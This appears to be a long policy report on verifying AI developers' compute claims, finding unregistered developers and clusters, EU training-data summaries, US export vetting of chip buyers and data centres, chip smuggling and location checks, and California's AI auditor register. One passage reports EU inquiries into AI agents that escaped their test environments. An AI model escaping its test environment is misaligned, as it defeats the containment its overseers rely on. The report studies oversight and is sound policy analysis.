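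Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they had not built one. The design covers only the data centre's outside connections. It is meant to stop a developer from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, and it wouldn't measure the compute used inside.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and use, among the things that can be verified today or soon, which is more optimistic than these experiments warrant. The claim is reasonable if a developer cooperates with auditors and opens its records. Without that cooperation, energy readings alone can leave very large amounts of work unexplained, as the A100 results show.

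The board expects more sophisticated on-chip checks to take a few years to develop and install widely. Experts disagree sharply about whether hardware that rival states could trust is feasible. Optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. A regulator checking a company might accept weaker guarantees than one state checking another, so a useful domestic system might still be possible even if the pessimists are right.

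### Trade secrets, company-owned clouds and foreign data centres

Developers may object that verification would expose trade secrets. The parameter method requires the size of the model and its training data, both of which competitors would like to know. The board adds that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Physical measurements carry a risk too. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that researchers have used them to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

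Erben and colleagues reply that officials should rely mainly on hardware figures, which are usually less sensitive than a model's design. They would also accept totals and averages in place of logs from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so complete logs would be unwieldy anyway. A facility meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million.

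Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, is another partial answer. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that runs on the developer's private data and discloses only the final result. The board warns that this probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state. Even so, secrecy is a fairly weak objection to a request for chip-hours and electricity bills, though a much stronger one to a fast probe on every chip.

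Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues concede that provider records are less valuable in these cases, because the company under investigation would be supplying evidence about itself. Electricity suppliers and chip sellers could still provide outside evidence of how large a cluster was and how long it ran.

Inspectors could also visit the data centre to check a declared run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, classes on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. There are few frontier developers, so the labour is less of an obstacle than it would be for a general register of data centres. Timing is a harder problem, because an inspector who arrives after training has finished can count the chips but has to rely on stored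 records for what they did. The review cites earlier work that describes a higher level of assurance, with short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but classes it as not yet feasible.

The EU faces a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. The AI Act still applies to a provider that puts its model on the European market, so the Commission can demand documents from the provider and test the model even if it was trained elsewhere. The Commission can't as easily compel a cloud provider or electricity company in another country to provide records. Erben and colleagues suggest cooperation with the United States and other governments, or a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations.

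A voluntary system would suit an honest developer just below the threshold, because an invoice could clear up doubts quickly. A dishonest developer could decline to take part, and its refusal would prove nothing. If the example developer had rented its chips in Texas, the Commission could obtain its token counts and reported running time under existing powers, but would probably need the developer's consent or American help to get the invoice for 12.7 million chip-hours.

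## Finding developers and computing clusters that did not register

To find developers that never registered, officials need to compare the register with a second list, drawn from evidence that developers didn't supply. A developer that never filed has given them no figures to check, and New York's staff could confirm every address on their register without learning that a company was missing.

### What a second list can show

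Suppose 12 developers are on a register, and officials use cloud companies' records to compile their own list of 10. Eight names appear on both. Officials now have two companies to question, and can estimate that the register covers 80 per cent of developers. They can also estimate the total:

N ≈ (R × L) / B

The register lists 12 developers (R), the second list has 10 (L), and 8 are on both (B), so the estimated total (N) is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The two lists contain 14 different developers, so the estimate implies that one more is on neither. The estimate is unstable with such small numbers. Seven developers on both lists would give a total of about 17, and nine would give about 13.

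The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a developer's chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for AI, since a famous company will probably be on both, while one that avoids publicity and owns its chips may be on neither. The estimated total would then be too low, and the register would look more complete than it is.

Officials can at least narrow the search, because relatively few companies have clusters big enough for a training run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues note. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that threshold in 100 days, and about 29,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer.

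| Possible second list | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' customer records | Companies that rent large amounts of computing | Developers with their own data centres; rentals split among providers |
| Reports from cluster owners | Size, location and owner of large clusters | Owners that don't report; the owners' customers |
| Chip sales records | First buyers of large numbers of chips | Resold or smuggled chips; chips that a company designs for itself |
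| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings and heavy electricity use | Small or shared sites; what the chips are doing |
| Public databases of models | Models that developers have announced | Models kept in-house |
| China's algorithm registry | AI services offered to the Chinese public | Models without a public service; training compute |

### Cloud customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require sellers to establish who their customers are. Banks already follow such rules to prevent money laundering. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify customers with access to more than a set amount of compute. According to Erben and colleagues, providers could collect information on a customer's corporate structure, beneficial owners and intended use of the compute. Officials could consult the records when they suspected a company, or require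 cloud providers to report certain cases.

Officials could use a know-your-customer (KYC) record to identify a large customer, but they would still have to ask what the customer was running. The record wouldn't prove a breach, because the customer might be running a chatbot and not training a model.

The United States began to set up a basic version. Executive Order 14110 required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models on their machines, and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this in January 2024, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule, because the rule also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which the revocation did not affect.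 Even a final rule would have done little for New York's list, because the reporting duty did not cover American developers.

Company-owned data centres are a bigger gap. A developer that trains on its own chips isn't anyone's cloud customer, so KYC is better at finding start-ups that rent chips than at finding the largest companies, which officials already know about. A developer could also split its rentals between providers. If the duty applied above 5,000 chips, a company could rent 2,000 from each of four providers, and none of them would have to identify it. Slow connections between distant data centres would make the training run harder, but officials could spot the pattern only by pooling the four providers' records. Foreign data centres would also pose the same problem for an EU scheme as they do for checks on declared runs.

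### Chips, buildings and electricity

Officials could also start by mapping large clusters and their owners. Part of this work needs no new law, because companies often announce their chip purchases. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. That many chips could carry out more than 100 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time, but Meta could also use them all for something else. A map can therefore identify companies that could have crossed the threshold, but not how many models they trained.

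A government can require reports from owners who don't announce their clusters. Executive Order 14110 set its limit for clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is roughly 100,000 H100 chips. This was too high to cover every relevant site, because a cluster of 29,000 H100s could have passed the order's own training threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days without its owner having to report the cluster. The limit would have to be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s to cover every cluster able to pass that threshold in the same time, and about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the EU threshold.

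Chip sellers could help find unregistered clusters by disclosing large sales. Their records would show where chips first went, but buyers can resell chips or smuggle them abroad. The records would also leave out chips that a company designs for its own use. Few chip sellers are in the EU, so the Commission would again depend on other governments.

Undeclared clusters could still show up in satellite images or electricity data. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a cluster of 29,000 chips draws about 41 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity supplier. A cluster of 3,000 chips draws only about 4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary data centre among other customers' machines. Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and think it may be best kept as a last resort against high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting. Under that limit, officials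 couldn't use it to find unknown developers, because they would need to suspect a specific company first.

### Two registers that measure electricity

The EU already has a database of large computing sites. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy performance every year. A cluster of 3,000 H100 chips draws about eight times as much, so the database should include nearly every site in the EU that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The AI Office could use it to find operators to question, but couldn't tell from energy figures which customers used a site or whether they trained a model there. The database also omits sites outside the EU, where models sold in Europe may have been trained.

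The energy database also relies on operators to fulfil a duty to register, so it has the same weakness as the list it would be used to check. An operator that wants to avoid attention may stay off both. Comparing the two could still reveal missing developers, but finding no discrepancies would be weak evidence that none were missing.

Russia's register of cryptocurrency miners is a closer parallel in one respect, because mining also uses large halls of specialised chips. Since November 2024, companies that mine have had to register with the Federal Tax Service. Individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a steady draw of about 8 kilowatts. Because the exemption depends on electricity use, a power company can find possible unregistered miners by reading its meters, although it still has to rule out other heavy users. An AI regulator can't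 read FLOP from a meter, as the tests of energy records showed.

Any compliance rate for registers like these depends on an estimate of how many sites never filed. If 1,000 sites file and officials think 2,000 should have, the rate is 50 per cent. If a later survey raises that estimate to 4,000, the rate falls to 25 per cent, though no operator has changed its behaviour.

### Lists of models already on the market

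The EU's duties mostly apply to models on the European market, and a company can't easily sell a model in secret. The AI Office could therefore start by looking for models rather than computing clusters. It could check the notifications it has received against the models that Epoch AI's public database estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because such a database depends heavily on what developers publish, it will miss models that a company uses only internally, and its compute estimates are rough for developers that keep their methods secret.

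Erben and colleagues suggest that a model's benchmark performance could reveal both undeclared training runs and understated ones, though the estimate would be equally rough in either case.

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes China's official algorithm registry as a comprehensive public list of generative AI tools released in the country. The registry includes famous companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, start-ups such as Moonshot AI, and many little-known developers. The AI Office could use it to find developers missing from its own records, but would then need to work out which of them offer a model in Europe.

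Businesses that build products on someone else's model are another source of information. They know the model is on the market and, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. They can tell whether they have received the documentation they are owed, but are unlikely to know whether the provider has notified the Commission.

### Missing training-data summaries

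Nobody outside the European Commission can count missing compute notifications, because providers file them confidentially. The nearest evidence is the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish, whether or not the model passes 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must include a list of all large public datasets used. Providers do not declare training compute in the summary, and one could publish it without notifying the Commission that its model was above the threshold.

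The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been looking for these summaries since before the Commission could enforce the duty. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) reported that the group had found none from any major provider. In March 2026, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four providers had summaries, all with small or open-source models.

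On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one. The lab left out older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. Only one of the 39 summaries came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. By 2 December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

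The researchers had to compile both halves of this count themselves. Maynard points out in *eu ai act training transparency* that nobody keeps an official list of published summaries. He found several by working backwards from an academic survey and from developers' descriptions of their models. The lab's researchers found some only by accident, and found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act. Some summaries counted as missing may therefore be on pages that nobody has found.

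Whether a model needs its own summary can also depend on interpretation. In August, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers acknowledge that Sol might not need its own if Luna is its base model, but they intend to treat such models separately and list Sol's summary as missing. Google covers whole families of models with one document. Adding 80 documents to 46 models therefore gives only an approximate total.

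The list of missing models may also be too short. In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi among the Chinese developers with recent models. In December none of the five was on either list, so they weren't counted in the compliance result. It is unclear whether all five now offer a model that needs a summary, but if they do, the result changes noticeably.

| What is counted | With summary | Without | Estimated coverage |
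|---|---|---|---|
| Models, August | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Models, December | 80 | 46 | 63% |
| Models, December, if 20 more were missing | 80 | 66 | 55% |
| Providers, December | 28 | 4 | 88% |
| Providers, December, with the five Chinese developers added | 28 | 9 | 76% |

Coverage by model fell slightly between August and December, even though the number of summaries doubled, because the list of missing models grew faster. Coverage by provider is much higher. Of the 46 missing models, 36 came from nine companies that had published a summary for at least one other model. Google had 14 of these. Only IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow had missing models and no published summaries. The study therefore mostly found gaps in the filings of known companies, and it provides little evidence about unknown developers.

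The table also counts vague summaries as found, so it measures whether providers filed, not whether they filed properly. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 questions for grading what each summary contains. In August the typical grade for transparency was a C.

### The AI Office's first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

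One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered how they complied with copyright rules. According to Euractiv, these companies had either not published a training-data summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. Mondaq says they had done neither.

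The difference affects the coverage estimate. If Mondaq is right, more than 30 providers had no summary in August. The 20 models that the AI Accountability Lab found without a summary could have come from at most 20 providers, so the AI Office would have known of at least 11 providers that the researchers had not listed. With at least 31 models lacking a summary instead of 20, the August coverage would be no more than 56 per cent. If Euractiv is right, some of the companies may have published a summary, so the number of requests isn't a reliable count of missing summaries.

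The Swiss news agency AWP noted that the Commission has not named the recipients. The news site Arab48 reported in October that they included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. By 2 December, the lab had found summaries from three more Chinese providers, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The requests may have prompted these summaries, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the companies could already have been preparing them.

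There is better evidence that the start of enforcement raised compliance. Four providers had published summaries in March. By 7 August, more than two weeks before the requests went out, there were 39 summaries. Providers had known since 2025 that they had to publish, but the large ones waited until they could be fined, or soon could be.

No fine for a missing summary is publicly known. The Commission has since concentrated on safety incidents at companies it knows well. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that the largest companies had answered the first safety questions, and that the AI Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped their test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported that the Commission planned formal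 proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These incidents show how hard it is to compile a complete record, even when the companies are famous. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The second list here was news reports, which are least likely to cover a small developer with an undeclared model.

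### Using summaries to find missing notifications

The published summaries could help the AI Office look for missing compute notifications, because the official template asks for the approximate size of the training data. Suppose a provider reports 10 trillion tokens for a dense model and has published its parameter count as 200 billion. By the parameter method, training took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission had no notification for that model, officials could question the provider and cite this estimate.

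This would work best for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can count. Providers may also tick a broad size band instead of giving a figure, so the estimate could fall on either side of the threshold. For closed models, the AI Office would have to ask for the compute figure that providers must keep in their technical documentation. The questions reported so far are about copyright and safety, not compute.

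In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. To find developers that did not register, that capacity would have to include people who search for undeclared models and clusters, since a team that only checks filings would never see them.

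## Approving data centres and chip buyers in advance

Foreign companies that want American AI chips benefit from being on a register, unlike developers, who may benefit from staying off one. Under the US Commerce Department's validated end user (VEU) programme, officials vet a foreign buyer once instead of licensing each shipment. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) launched the programme in June 2007 for Chinese companies that bought chipmaking equipment and other goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS added a version for data centres in 2024.

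### How officials approve a buyer and remove one

When an exporter applies for an ordinary licence, several agencies review the goods, the recipient and the stated use. The VEU programme focuses most of this scrutiny on the buyer. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an applicant had to list the goods it wanted and the sites that would receive them, and agree to let American officials visit. Commerce staff confirmed who owned the company, assessed its compliance plan, compared its claims with its licensing and enforcement record, and considered whether the goods suited its business. Intelligence agencies vetted the parties named in the application.

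The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce and is chaired by Commerce, according to BIS. The committee had to be unanimous to approve a buyer, but needed only a majority to remove one. It could ask for a visit before voting, but made no visits for the first five companies because its members already knew them from years of licence applications.

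Approved companies had to certify that they would use the goods only at the listed sites and for civilian purposes. Commerce could add conditions for each company, such as requiring it to screen its customers or limiting the kinds of chips it made with the equipment. Every six months, staff reviewed each company using its reports, public data and intelligence. Once shipments began, they also checked export records and data from the American sellers. These records gave Commerce independent evidence of what a company had received, but officials would usually have to visit to find out how it had used the goods.

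### What GAO found in 2008

In a year-long review, GAO's auditors interviewed officials and industry representatives, analysed licensing data and visited approved companies in Beijing and Shanghai. They found that Commerce had approved buyers before it had a dependable way to inspect them. In October 2007, the month Commerce named the first five companies, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese companies needed its permission to host foreign officials investigating export controls. It also asked Commerce not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for visits.

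In the meantime, Commerce tried to use a 2004 agreement that covered checks on goods shipped under ordinary licences and required a statement from the Chinese ministry about the end user. The VEU rules didn't require such statements, so Commerce had to ask the approved companies to obtain them voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers preferred to keep using ordinary licences because the statements took so much time and paperwork. Commerce had asked for one on-site review, but the two governments postponed it. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing didn't know of any procedures for conducting one.

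GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme in China until it had both an agreement and procedures. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 agreement provided a framework for all export control inspections in China, that procedures for choosing whom to visit already existed, and that staff should plan each visit case by case. GAO replied that the selection procedures were still drafts, and that Commerce had designed its general procedures for narrower checks on individual shipments. Commerce might have been able to arrange an inspection, but only with the company's goodwill and the ministry's consent. GAO's evidence shows this gap in oversight but doesn't show that an approved company had misused anything.

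There was also little trade under the programme to inspect. Only about 6 per cent of American chipmaking equipment exported to China since October 2007 had gone through it, and only one of the three companies approved for such equipment or materials had received any.

Ordinary licences didn't guarantee an inspection either. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them (62 per cent) required a check after shipment. GAO described the checks made as limited, but Commerce barred it from publishing the number because it might help violators. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate what share of the required checks took place, or tell whether the VEU programme was better or worse than the system it replaced.

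Critics also faulted the screening. Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008) reported military ties at two approved companies. If the report was right, a review involving the intelligence agencies should have caught those ties, although they don't prove that either company diverted goods. By December 2008, BIS had drafted a regulation to suspend the programme, according to The Washington Times (2008).

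The programme was still in use many years later. In December 2024, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* removed companies from the programme and added others to the Entity List, the government's main list of foreign parties under special export restrictions. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew further approvals from the end of 2025, including those for Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. A company that loses its approval can still buy American equipment, but its suppliers need licences again.

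### Extending approval to data centres

A data centre is harder to vet than a chip factory because customers anywhere in the world can use its chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a separate approval for data centres from 2 October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe, although that assurance doesn't by itself allow American officials to inspect the chips. Commerce thus involved the host government from the start, which it had failed to do in China.

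In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS widened the scheme through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule split data-centre approval into two types. A universal VEU could use a single authorisation for data centres in many countries, but had to keep most of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries (McPherson, 2025, *BIS Ending Validated End User (VEU) Program*). A national VEU could operate in specified countries that were not under an arms embargo.

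Both types had to meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allowed applicants to show either a track record or a credible plan. The original programme had favoured companies with a long licensing history, which a new data centre lacks. Accepting plans made the scheme workable for new sites, but it also made later inspections more important, because officials would be approving something that did not yet exist.

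The scheme had been in place for only a short time when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Formal repeal took another eighteen months, and the vetting requirements were still in the published regulations in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during that period about which parts of the rule still applied.

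| Version | Who could get approval | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original VEU programme, June 2007 | Companies with a record of civilian use, first in China | BIS has revoked approvals in China; law firms do not list the wider programme among the November repeals |
| Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Foreign data centres, with assurances from the host country | Repealed November 2026 |
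| Universal and national VEUs, January 2025 | Data-centre operators that met security standards | Unenforced from May 2025; repealed November 2026 |
| Approved companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), July 2026 | G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies | In force; approval of G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless they meet a condition |

### What applies in December 2026

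BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both list the Data Center VEU among the provisions the rule repeals. Data centres outside the UAE therefore no longer have a general route to advance approval like the one created in 2024. The rule instead requires sellers to find out whom a data centre serves.

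An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The rule therefore covers customers well below the size that would put a developer on an AI register.

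An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If it starts to serve a Chinese customer above the limit after the chips arrive, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, which is 90 days from 19 November.

Exporters must collect information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This pressures data centres to answer, but they can still answer falsely. Exporters also want to make the sale, and in GAO's undercover test, sellers of radioactive material accepted forged licences and shipped the goods. A VEU committee could compare an applicant's claims with intelligence reports, which ordinary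 exporters don't have.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments every month. The exemption gives smugglers a new reason to falsely claim an American parent, so BIS would need to check the ownership details in those reports.

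In the UAE, named companies can still receive chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the US government justified better export terms for the country partly by its help against Iran and its investment in the United States. These are reasons to favour an ally, but they are little evidence of how well officials vetted any particular data centre. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews it. Export control experts told the outlet that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how the two companies could meet it.

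Chips sold directly to China always need a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain less powerful chips. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also check its customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. Before export, an independent, US-based third party must test the chips in every shipment.

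This testing can confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, but it can't show who will use them. For that, American officials rely on the Chinese recipient's checks of its own customers, which they may struggle to inspect if the obstacles GAO found in 2008 remain. For now, the conditions apply to little trade in the best of these chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced model it could export to China under licence.

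### How many chips go astray, and who diverts them

A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites this finding to dispute a 2025 claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $1 billion would buy 20,000 to 33,000 chips. About 3,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so the diverted chips could supply roughly seven to eleven training runs of that size at once.

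Other figures come from narrower evidence. Senator Mike Rounds' office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That implies at least $800 million in deals over an unstated period. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Adding these figures together could count the same chips twice. Each covers only what journalists or investigators found, so it can suggest a minimum but not a total.

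Trade data, by contrast, tend to overstate smuggling. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many stayed in local data centres that rented computing to Chinese companies. Counting all the unexpected imports as smuggled would wrongly include the chips that stayed.

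The legal status of the rented chips is also disputed. BIS says a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on such past arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, a count of illegally supplied chips would include some that never left Malaysia.

To judge how well accreditation works, we need to know how many chips approved buyers received and how many they diverted. The figures above include neither number. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Before November 2026, exporters generally didn't need a licence to supply such a company in Malaysia or Singapore,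 so no official had to vet it.

| How the chips reach a barred user | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An approved buyer resells them | Accreditation and later inspections |
| An approved data centre rents them to a barred customer | Accreditation and the data centre's customer checks |
| A shell company buys them where no licence is necessary | Whether the rules cover enough countries and buyers |
| A buyer obtains a licence with a false application | Vetting of licence applicants |
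| Staff at a seller help to disguise the destination | The seller's internal controls |

The known prosecutions mostly fall outside the first two rows. In November 2025, the Justice Department brought a case over chips allegedly smuggled through Thailand and Malaysia. Singapore charged three men with fraud earlier that year, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of the defendants in the March 2026 case was a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). If the charges are true, that scheme had help from inside the industry, and vetting buyers might not have prevented it. These cases are still accusations, and they may not be representative because they include only the smugglers prosecutors found.

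The evidence on vetting should improve now that chip exports to five more countries need licences. A shell company in Malaysia that claims to run a data centre will need a licensing officer's approval, unless it qualifies for the American exemption. If chips are still diverted through licensed buyers there, that will be evidence about how well the vetting works.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check on chips after delivery without sending an inspector. Grunewald describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time taken sets a maximum distance between them:

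d ≤ c × t / 2

The chip's distance from the server, d, is at most ct/2, where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time between sending a signal and receiving the chip's reply. Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres, which rules out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

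A fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location because a smuggler can't make a reply arrive sooner. A slow reply is inconclusive, since either a smuggler or a congested network could have delayed it. The method assumes that nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. With a copy, a computer in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a chip in China. Officials also need to know which chips to contact, and to follow up on those that stop answering.

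The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would write such checks into law. Its wording has changed since then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, presented it as a location verification bill. But ZDNet Korea reported that the text didn't force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and accepted some existing security practices instead. That version would mainly have required companies to strengthen their checks and report suspected diversion.

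Anonymous sources told Eastland that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The version she describes would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

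Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Transformer reports that developers had already demonstrated delay-based verification on H100 chips, and that companies used the underlying technology commercially, which weakens the objection about feasibility. The objection that tracking was untested still has some force, because a demonstration doesn't show how a system would cope with smugglers who try to defeat it.

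Nvidia itself took a step in this direction on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The requirement may miss a shell company that buys from a distributor and never presents itself as a cloud provider. Even accurate location reports do not address remote access, because a chip can stay in the Malaysian data centre where its owner declared it and still be used to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

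## Registering and accrediting the auditors

Officials who can't examine AI developers themselves can require developers to hire outside auditors, but the officials must then check that the auditors are honest and competent. This can be harder than checking the developers, because an auditing firm may be small and unknown, and outsiders rarely see enough of its work to judge it.

A government can register auditors, accredit them, or do both. A firm that had never tested a large language model could still register as an auditor of frontier models by truthfully stating its members' names, address and methods. An accreditor would have to check for that experience and reject the firm. California enacted both kinds of law in September 2026. AB 1405 registers auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

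### California's register of AI auditors

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A consultant who checks whether a developer follows its legally required safety procedures would have to register, but a laboratory that only tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon might not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

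Applicants must give their business name, contact details, the California laws under which they conduct audits, any relevant certifications, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency publishes all this with a registration number.

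AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to disclose who owns them when they apply to register. New York asks private AI developers for this information, and it would be at least as useful to collect from auditors, because AB 1405 bars them from auditing a company if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If an investor in an AI company also owned its auditor, the registry wouldn't show it.

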